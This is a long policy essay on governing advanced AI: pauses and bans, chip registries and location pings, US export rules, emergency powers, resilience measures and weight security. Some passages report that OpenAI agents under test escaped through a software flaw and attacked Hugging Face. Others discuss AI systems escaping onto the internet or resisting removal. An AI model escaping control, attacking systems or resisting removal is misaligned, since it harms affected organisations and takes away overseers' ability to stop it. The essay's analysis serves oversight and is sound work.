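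Even a worldwide pause on large training runs could be dangerous to lift if research continued, because several years of progress might arrive at once. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer would need only a sixty-fourth of the compute after four years to reach the same level of ability. Research would probably slow down without large experiments, so this is an upper estimate. In a draft treaty published in November 2025, MIRI proposes a lower cap of 10²⁴ operations and restrictions on some algorithm research. This would make the ban more consistent, but it would also require controlling what researchers may study.

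The timeline affects the two parts of the Sanders and Casar bill in opposite ways. If superintelligence is 30 years away, the permanent ban would do little harm for most of that time, because nobody could build what it forbids. It could still be a mistake if researchers learned how to make such a system safe and Congress failed to repeal the ban. The Future of Life Institute's public statement of October 2025 avoids this problem by calling for a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it.

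The pause is expensive from the first day, whatever the timeline. The sponsors say companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, so halting the most advanced work would probably cost far more than the $100 billion rule in the earlier example. If human-level AI is 30 years away, the pause would delay it by a few years at a time when little is at stake. If it is three years away, the same delay might cover the whole period in which people could still make the technology safe, provided the other leading countries also stop. A government that takes both possibilities seriously has a fairly good case for passing a narrow, conditional ban on superintelligence now, but to justify the pause it would need much better evidence that the danger is close.

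## Could a government find and stop a dangerous AI project?

A ban, a pause or an emergency order works only if officials know who is training dangerous systems and can make them stop. In 2013 Hallquist assumed that a worried US government could do both. A commenter replied that AI research needs only a PC, so nobody could police it.

Hallquist was mostly right about finding large projects. Companies train the most capable models on tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Nick Marsh argues that American intelligence agencies could locate most of the world's AI computing power without other governments' help, because data centres are large and run hot.

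But a government can know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for. Officials knew where to find OpenAI in July 2026, but this didn't reveal that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face. Marsh thinks much of the work on AGI already happens out of sight. He wants Congress to set up a small joint committee, perhaps for two years, that could subpoena company leaders and handle classified information.

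The commenter was wrong about the leading models, but the claim will become more accurate as training requires fewer chips. At the rate of improvement Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need only about 1,600 in four years. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and a cluster that size needs only a few megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre can supply. So a government can probably find the first project to reach a dangerous ability, but may miss many of the projects that copy it a few years later.

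Open-weight models make dangerous AI projects harder to find and stop. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, remove the safety training and run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. Shutting down the developer afterwards does not remove those copies. An AI system that escaped onto the internet would also be hard to stop. Benjamin Todd points out in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that nobody can currently track all the computers such a system might be using, or switch them off quickly.

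### Why chips?

AI development needs algorithms, data and computing power. People can copy the first two for almost nothing, but not the third. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why this makes chips a good point of control:

- Large clusters are detectable, because they fill big buildings and use a lot of power.
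- Chips are excludable. A seller can refuse to hand over a physical object, whereas a published algorithm is available to everyone.
- Computing power is quantifiable, so officials can set limits and check them.
- Very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC needs for them.

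A government can use these properties to see who is building large systems, influence who gets the chips, and enforce rules. But the same chips also run medical research and customer service, so an inspector can use chip counts only to decide where to look.

### Registries, customer checks and pings

A chip registry records who owns each powerful AI chip and where it is. Marsh would start one with intelligence on foreign data centres and mandatory reports from American ones. Officials could also compare the registry with manufacturers' production records. If a factory shipped 100,000 chips to customers and the registry lists only 93,000, officials would need an explanation for the other 7,000.

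Registries don't help much when a company rents computing power instead of buying chips. In that case, the cloud provider has to check its customers, as a bank does before opening an account. It asks who owns the customer, directly or through other companies, and whether the customer is acting for someone else.

Location verification checks whether a chip is where its owner says it is. In the strictest version, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply comes back within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in China. Delays can only make a chip look further away than it is. To evade the check, a smuggler would have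 to extract the key or keep the chip offline, and a long silence would be a reason to inspect.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). In November Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

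An announcement by Nvidia soon made Foster's account more believable. On 30 November the company said that cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for US government audits, as Maggie Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. So tracking is feasible when the customer cooperates, but it is harder when a smuggler has the machine and plenty of time to tamper with it.

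### What American law now covers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. Its policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration never enforced. A year later BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and began to judge each application separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

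The January rule (Federal Register, 2026) still set conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers received, buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory had to test every shipment. By 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of the H200, the most advanced chip it could license for China.

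Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them in countries such as Malaysia. Since 19 November, BIS has required a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo.

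A chip's score on this measure is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s, close to the figure of 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

DeepSeek says training V3 took 2.788 million chip hours, which would be about five months on 750 similar chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the state laws, is about 30 times larger and would take nearly 13 years. So the rule would stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model on rented chips without a licence, but not from training something like V3. The rule's threshold applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, so a company could apparently also rent chips in several unlinked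 centres and run many copies of a finished model.

The rule covers chips that are already installed. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), operators that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, and the rule also covers training a model for a restricted company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre withholds information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, though American companies there are exempt if they report monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also ended a control on exporting the weights of advanced models.

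BIS may not have the authority for all this. It used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House passed the bill in January. BIS now claims that large rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks. A data centre that relied on the earlier advice could reasonably complain, and a court might agree.

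### The chip bills in Congress

Congress could settle the question. Eastland reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. The combined bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for half a century.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. Eastland reports that the block would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an earlier version of the bill as a permanent ban. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chip-making tools and have American officials negotiate with allies before applying those controls abroad.

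The Chip Security Act matters most for finding a hidden project. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Laiba Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections would meet this requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because someone who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips first. Congress's budget office (CBO 2026) says a legal attestation might also count. The bill's usefulness therefore depends heavily on whether the department requires timed pings to locate the chips or accepts a signed statement.

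### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was a major buyer of Nvidia's chips. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 for possible breaches of export controls. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list a month later, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal case. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so American suppliers now need licences to sell to them, which the department will normally refuse.

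Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* reports that the company denies it. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary is also on the US blacklist, calls that listing a mistake and plans to challenge it.

The case weakens Hallquist's assumption even if Megaspeed did nothing wrong. The authorities spent about two years investigating where the chips were, which a working registry might have shown in days. They were also investigating a known customer of an American company, not a secret laboratory. A listing restricts only future supplies and does not switch off or recover chips that a company already has. If the allegations are true, two years would have been enough to train several models.

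Criminal cases can deter smugglers, but they usually begin after the chips have left the country. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

### What can a president order?

If officials found a dangerous project at an American company that had broken no law, the president would have two obvious emergency powers to turn to, but Congress designed neither to stop such a project.

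The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders first and allocate scarce materials and facilities to national defence. Section 705 lets the government demand reports and inspect premises, and Marsh thinks it could probably support a registry of chips inside the United States. But the Act is mainly meant to get companies to produce things, and no section plainly lets a president order a company to stop training a model. An inventive lawyer might argue that the government could commandeer the data centre for defence work. Most of the Act's powers also expire every few years unless Congress renews them.

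The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block transactions that involve a foreign interest in property, but only after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. A president could use it against a foreign company renting American chips, but it is poorly suited to stopping a Californian company that trains its own model on its own machines. The Act also exempts "informational materials", which helped TikTok defeat President Trump's attempted ban in 2020, and a company might argue that the exemption covers software or model weights. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not authorise tariffs, so judges are willing to read it narrowly.

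A president who acted without clear authority could also quickly lose in court. During the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. A company might well obey a president's order and sue afterwards, especially if it feared its own system. But a court could lift the order before anyone had made the system safe.

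This is why several proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, would write the power into law beforehand. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend work on a model, which is more valuable than a power over deployment alone because a model can escape before its developer deploys it.

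A government with the legal authority to stop a project also needs a way to carry out the order. Developers would need a tested procedure for stopping every copy of a model that they control, including copies on rented machines. Todd thinks engineers could design chips that people can switch off remotely. The "off switch" in Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would also include monitoring of large training runs and an emergency response in several countries at once. Many people would support an off switch in principle but disagree about who should control it.

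### Projects in other countries

The US government has no legal authority over data centres in China, so stopping a Chinese project would take either an agreement or sabotage. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

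A channel like this could be useful if an AI system escaped and one government needed to tell the other that the escape was not an attack. But it does not show either government what the other is training. Marsh thinks a deal to limit training could collapse if one side suspected the other of hiding chips or of using its declared chips to train forbidden models.

A registry would address the first suspicion, especially if each country could check the other's records against its own intelligence. For the second, Marsh proposes converting data centres so that they can run approved models but cannot train new ones. Companies would keep most of their revenue, so they would have less reason to fight the deal. Nobody has a complete working system of this kind yet, and Marsh wants public funding for research and for trials in small American data centres. Large-scale conversion would need an agency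 with a few thousand vetted installers and auditors. As a first step, he suggests the two countries agree only to be open about their progress and to let each other verify large data centres.

China may be willing to negotiate. Todd argues that China has more reason than the United States to accept a slowdown, because it is behind in AI. But the longer governments wait, the harder it will be to verify an agreement, because the world has more chips every year and China makes more of its own.

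Hallquist raised the alternative of sabotage when he mentioned Stuxnet. Barnett and Scher consider a world in which countries hold back AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Each project's security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to look inside and interfere. That balance would be hard to maintain, and a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers.

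### What are the drawbacks?

Surveillance is a smaller problem while the rules cover only large data centres. A registry of their chips contains little information about private individuals, although customer checks and monitoring of what the chips are running could expose trade secrets. The problem gets worse as training gets cheaper. If a few hundred chips, and eventually a few gaming PCs, can train a dangerous AI, the government has to apply the rules to smaller amounts of computing power or accept that it will miss projects. At some point, that would mean watching ordinary people's computers, and the money would be better spent on defending against misuse.

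A government with the power to switch off dangerous AI systems could also use it against its political opponents' systems. Marsh thinks adding AI expertise to the government poses a fairly minor danger, because he considers the United States hard to take over by coup and worries more about company leaders acting in secret. But a remote switch would give the government much more power than extra expertise would, so Winter and Bullock had good reason to leave broad emergency powers off their list. It would be safer to require approval from more than one official, review by a court within days, and a public report afterwards. The switch would also have to be secure against hackers, since a foreign government that gained control of it could disable a large part of the American economy.

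Hallquist also expected companies to escape regulation by moving to Europe or South Korea. They can move their headquarters quite easily, but a large data centre takes years to build, and American export rules apply to the chips in any country. Those rules give the United States an advantage only as long as the best chips depend on American technology.

Export controls give other countries a reason to end that dependence, as Ord warned. They also put the two aims of chip policy in conflict, because a strict ban on sales may slow China's AI now but make Chinese projects harder to see later. A Chinese company that makes its own chips need not design them to respond to a ping or list them in a registry, both of which are possible with chips bought from Nvidia.

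Marsh is unsure whether export controls do more good than harm, and opinions at the AI Futures Project vary. A larger American lead could give American companies time to be careful, and fear of losing could lead China to negotiate. But a larger lead could also convince American leaders that they don't need a deal. This uncertainty applies mainly to controls that deny chips to China. The case for tracking chips is much stronger, because knowing where they are is useful for a ban on sales, a treaty or an emergency shutdown.

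### What has to start early?

The Commerce Department can blacklist a company in a day, and a president can declare an emergency with a signature. The government can wait for evidence of danger before taking these steps if Congress has already decided who may order a shutdown, on what grounds and for how long.

Governments can't delay tracking in the same way, because they would have to find every chip sold without a record later. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year. If registration starts now, chips already sold will make up only an eighth of the stock in three years. If it starts in three years, officials will have eight times as much unrecorded computing power to find. Secure location checks may also need new hardware. Designing it takes years, and replacing older chips with it takes longer.

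Converting data centres so that they cannot train models would take longest, because engineers would have to invent a reliable method, test it against people trying to defeat it, and train the inspectors. Officials from both countries would then have to trust the result.

A government that expects human-level AI in 30 years could reasonably limit this conversion work to research and small trials. It should still start the registry now, because the cost is low and better tracking would help enforce existing export controls. CBO expects the Chip Security Act to cost companies less than the threshold that federal law sets for expensive mandates.

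## Which protections help even if human-level AI never comes?

Chip registries and shutdown orders are ways to control who builds powerful AI. A government can instead leave AI companies mostly alone and make the rest of society harder to hurt. A hospital with well-maintained computers, for example, is safer from hackers whether or not they use AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They think AI is a "normal" technology like electricity and the internet, which may transform the economy, but only over decades, and which people will continue to control. They want governments to plan for that future instead of restricting AI to guard against a superintelligence that may never exist.

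### Why they expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and changing how people work, which takes time. Epic, a hospital software company, made a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually means the doctor already suspects an infection. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. Even where mistakes do little harm, people change their habits slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

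*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasters behind *AI 2027* at the AI Futures Project, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious users. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to buy anything. That figure is weak evidence of how much the doctors relied on ChatGPT, so it doesn't contradict the low share of working hours spent using AI. The paper's better argument is that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most. If an AI company can use its own models to speed up its research, it makes little difference how long hospitals take to adopt AI.

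Slow adoption is also weak evidence that misuse will be slow to spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Criminals don't have to reorganise a business before they can use AI to attack one. Narayanan and Kapoor's case on safety therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on whether governments will pay for good defences.

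### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can build a model that nobody can misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will use it to sell shoes or steal passwords. They think it makes more sense to improve email filters, browsers and staff training, which also stop attackers who don't use AI.

Most of the policies Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend in "AI as Normal Technology" would help however AI develops. They want governments to fund research on AI risks, hire technical experts, build early-warning systems, protect independent researchers and whistleblowers, and strengthen the free press and protections for workers against shocks of any kind. They are more cautious about promoting open-weight models and competition, which would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence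 harder to control.

"AI as Normal Technology" opposes "nonproliferation", its term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread, and training gets cheaper every year, so these limits would be hard to enforce. If only a few companies may build advanced models, thousands of products will depend on the same few models, and a single flaw could affect them all. The paper also argues that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people reject. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because people who fear AI have not agreed to bear the risk either.

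In a 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their economics but thought AI's dangers could justify stopping companies from releasing some products. They wanted supporters of such restrictions to explain where the restrictions would end. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, an early draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. The government also restricted exports of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. But Narayanan and Kapoor consider chip export controls a modest intervention, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

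The main weakness of resilience is that it is harder to carry out than a restriction, which only a few companies have to obey. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation from thousands of organisations, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides support.

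### What happened in 2026?

The American economy has behaved roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In May 2026 growth was about average and unemployment was below 5%. Thompson noted that employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable to AI. In August Narayanan and Kapoor published early evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. This is relevant to the other side's forecast, but it comes from only two case studies.

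The Hugging Face hack is harder for them to explain. They had argued that the risks come mainly from using AI, not from developing it, and that a system would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested at OpenAI, and no criminal had told them to do it. But the agents escaped through a software flaw, and better computer security can remove such flaws or limit the damage they do.

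High test scores don't show which side is right, because both sides predicted them. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, they agreed that AI would probably soon match human experts on most existing tests but might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) offer a way to plan defences without knowing when a dangerous ability will arrive. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI abilities that people can already use. They don't think adaptation can replace controls on the models, but they expect those controls to weaken as more people can afford to train AI.

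Society can act before someone misuses AI, between the misuse and the first harm, and after the first harm. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff. Suppose the company makes weapons and the criminal wants to steal a design to sell to a foreign government.

- **Avoid.** The company stops publishing its engineers' names and contact details, so the criminal has fewer targets. A realistic threat of prison may put some criminals off entirely.
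- **Defend.** Filters block some of the emails, and trained staff report others. If an engineer still gives away a password, the thief can't open the most sensitive files without a colleague's approval.
- **Remedy.** If the thief gets the files anyway, some of them are fakes that the company planted, so the buyer can't be sure which designs work. The government makes it less attractive for engineers to go abroad and supply the unwritten know-how. Meanwhile the company resets its passwords and warns other firms about the attack.

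A company's expected annual loss from attacks is the number of attacks a year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage when one does. With invented numbers, ten attacks a year, a 10% chance of success and $20 million of damage give an expected loss of $20 million a year. If the company halves the number of attacks, cuts the chance of success to 2% and halves the damage, the loss falls to $1 million. None of these measures has to be close to perfect, because their effects multiply. But a better AI model could make attacks more frequent, more convincing and more damaging at once, and those increases would multiply too.

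Adaptation is often slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking came decades after people understood the harm. Governments therefore need to know which defences they can have ready in time.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA from suppliers. AI might help a terrorist plan a biological attack, but the terrorist would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. A supplier that screens its orders uses software to compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a good reason for ordering the DNA, and an expert reviews anything suspicious.

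Many large suppliers do this voluntarily. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline.

In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would cover every gene synthesis supplier that sells to American customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, suppliers would also face audits and have to help detect customers who split an order between several companies, and a company could be liable for up to $750,000. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

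Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory checks as part of its Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states have to approve.

Screening only works if suppliers do it well. In an FBI-approved test, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore too confident when they wrote that defences against existing bioterrorism would also work against the AI-assisted kind. But they were right about where to put the defences, because the solution was better screening.

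A government could probably make screening compulsory within a year or two, since the software already exists and some of it is free. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also regards it as a near-term measure. The main burden is the time experts spend on suspicious orders. A law that covers everyone would stop careless suppliers from undercutting careful ones. Screening would still be worth having if AI progress stopped, because people worried about bioterrorism long before chatbots existed.

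### Fixing software faster

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that powerful tools can help defenders comes from cybersecurity. For years, programs called fuzzers have found software flaws by trying far more unusual inputs than a person could. Attackers can use them too, but defenders know their own systems better and can fix what they find. By May 2025, Google's free fuzzing service had helped fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software.

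Security fixes only work once people install them. Microsoft had released a fix before the WannaCry worm spread around the world in May 2017, but many British hospitals hadn't installed it. The health service cancelled thousands of appointments, and the government later estimated the cost at £92 million.

Early access to capable models can give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which let selected companies and open-source groups use its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview to look for software flaws. Suppose defenders get such a model three months before attackers have anything similar. If programmers need one month to write the fixes and hospitals need four months to install them, the hospitals will be exposed for two months. Halving the installation time would close that gap, but a better model for finding flaws would not, because most of the delay is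 in installation.

Many of those programmers are unpaid. In 2024 an engineer discovered that someone had spent about two years winning the trust of the tired volunteer behind XZ Utils, a compression tool, to plant a back door in it. AI can add to the volunteers' work. The maintainers of curl, which countless programs use to transfer data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after people sent in too many worthless AI-written reports. Narayanan and Kapoor want more bug bounties, but these help little if nobody has time to read the reports. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use through Glasswing but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, which seems the wrong balance if the projects are short of people. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has paid open-source developers for maintenance since 2022, and other governments could easily do the same.

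AI can also write some of the fixes. By the end of a two-year competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA in August 2025, the finalists' systems had found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 68%, at an average cost of about $152 per task. These were test problems, and hospitals would still have to install any repairs.

A government could start paying maintainers within months. Replacing old hospital equipment that can no longer receive updates would take years and cost far more. The US government seems to be moving in the wrong direction. In March 2026, a brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, described key cybersecurity institutions as "weakened or dissolved". These protections would help even if AI stopped improving, because hospitals would still need to defend against existing models and ordinary criminals.

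### Protecting model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five levels of security according to which attackers each should stop. The report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote it.

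| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
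| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company can make a good start on protecting a model's weights from theft by keeping fewer copies, giving fewer employees access and limiting how fast data can leave the building. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, which gives guards much longer to notice.

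The companies publish little about where they stand on this scale, partly because the information could help attackers. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures should stop most attackers, but not the most sophisticated state operations or insiders. That suggests SL3 at best. The Hugging Face hack raises doubts about OpenAI's security too, though the company may guard its weights more carefully than its test systems. A confidential inspection by a government security agency would provide much better evidence.

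The lower levels mostly require familiar precautions that a company can introduce within months. The highest would take years of research and help from national security agencies, and it would slow down the company's own researchers, which may be its biggest drawback. Even at that level, a company could lose its methods. RAND has since extended the five levels to "algorithmic insights", which are much harder to contain because they are in documents, conversations and employees' heads.

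Protecting model weights from theft is the measure that would lose the most value if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Narayanan and Kapoor think that public models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. If so, a stolen model would soon be worth little, because anyone could download something similar. Protecting weights is also not adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' sense, because it controls who gets a dangerous ability but does nothing about what happens afterwards. It is still worth doing, but the case for public funding is weaker than for DNA screening or safer hospital computers.

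### When the attacker is the AI

All these defences work best against people, whose abilities and motives are fairly familiar. An AI system that pursued its own aims could be very different. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by such a system speculative, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They also think the defences against misuse would help against it. This is partly true, since a rogue system can't use a flaw that somebody has already fixed.

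In the joint essay, they agreed with the *AI 2027* team that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values and intentions. Both sides also expected tests to keep missing some failures, and neither would let current AI systems control critical infrastructure. They disagreed about how long other safeguards could make up for poor alignment. The *AI 2027* team thought those safeguards would work for weaker systems but fail as AI became increasingly superhuman.

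Using AI for defence increases the danger that Narayanan and Kapoor see in relying on a few companies. If thousands of hospitals let the same model repair their software, it will already have access to their systems, and a hidden fault in it could affect all of them at once. Hospitals can reduce the risk by having people or a different model check the repairs, but this slows down the patching that the AI was supposed to speed up.

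Remedies are the least reliable protection. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from important roles, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers. This works only while people still have the power to remove them, so governments also need research into building AI systems that won't resist removal.

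## How did "nanotechnology" funding come to exclude molecular manufacturing?

Research into AI systems that won't resist removal needs money, and much of it would have to be public. Hallquist's third doubt in 2013 was that public money doesn't go to work on distant goals, even when a programme is named for them, and nanotechnology was one of his two examples. Its history is unusually easy to follow because Congress changed a phrase in a bill in 2003 and an industry lobbyist later told a reporter about his group's part in the change.

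### A word with two meanings

The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi coined "nanotechnology" in 1974 for very precise machining. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the word famous with a different meaning in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right place to bond and could build almost any object, including more assemblers. Drexler expected clean factories, space settlement and something close to immortality, but he also wrote a chapter on the dangers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) quotes his warning that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines pose basic threats" to people and to life on Earth. Drexler thought somebody would eventually build assemblers, so he wanted society to prepare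 for them.

By the late 1990s people were using "nanotechnology" more loosely. Smith's (1998) master's thesis, *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program*, describes "molecular nanotechnology" as an international field with more than $1 billion a year in investment. Nobody was spending close to that much on assemblers, so most of the money must have gone to ordinary chemistry, physics and materials science.

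President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in January 2000. He said some of its goals might take 20 years or more, and that this was a reason for the government to fund it. Officials defined the field by size. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) still defines nanotechnology as understanding and controlling matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, where materials can behave in unusual ways. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick.) That range already included many catalysts, polymers and proteins, and it soon included computer chips. Drexler began calling his goal "molecular manufacturing" to limit the confusion.

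The working parts of an assembler would also be in that range, so the definition did not exclude molecular manufacturing. But thousands of other projects could now compete for the same money, and most could produce results within a few years.

### How a definition steers money

The NNI gives out no grants. *A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Research Council review that Congress ordered, describes the NNI as a way to coordinate the agencies that give grants. The definition of nanotechnology therefore matters mostly inside those agencies.

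Suppose a chemist has spent ten years studying gold particles 50 nanometres wide, and an engineer wants to design a molecular conveyor belt for a factory that may not exist for decades. An agency publishes a call for nanotechnology proposals. The chemist can add the new word to the title of an old project. Both applicants meet the size rule, and nobody has forbidden molecular manufacturing. The agency sends the proposals to reviewers who are mostly chemists and physicists, because they have a record in the field as the agency defines it. These reviewers want early results, and the chemist has plenty, while the engineer has only calculations. The engineer gets nothing. The chemist gets the grant, publishes more papers and reviews other people's proposals the next year.

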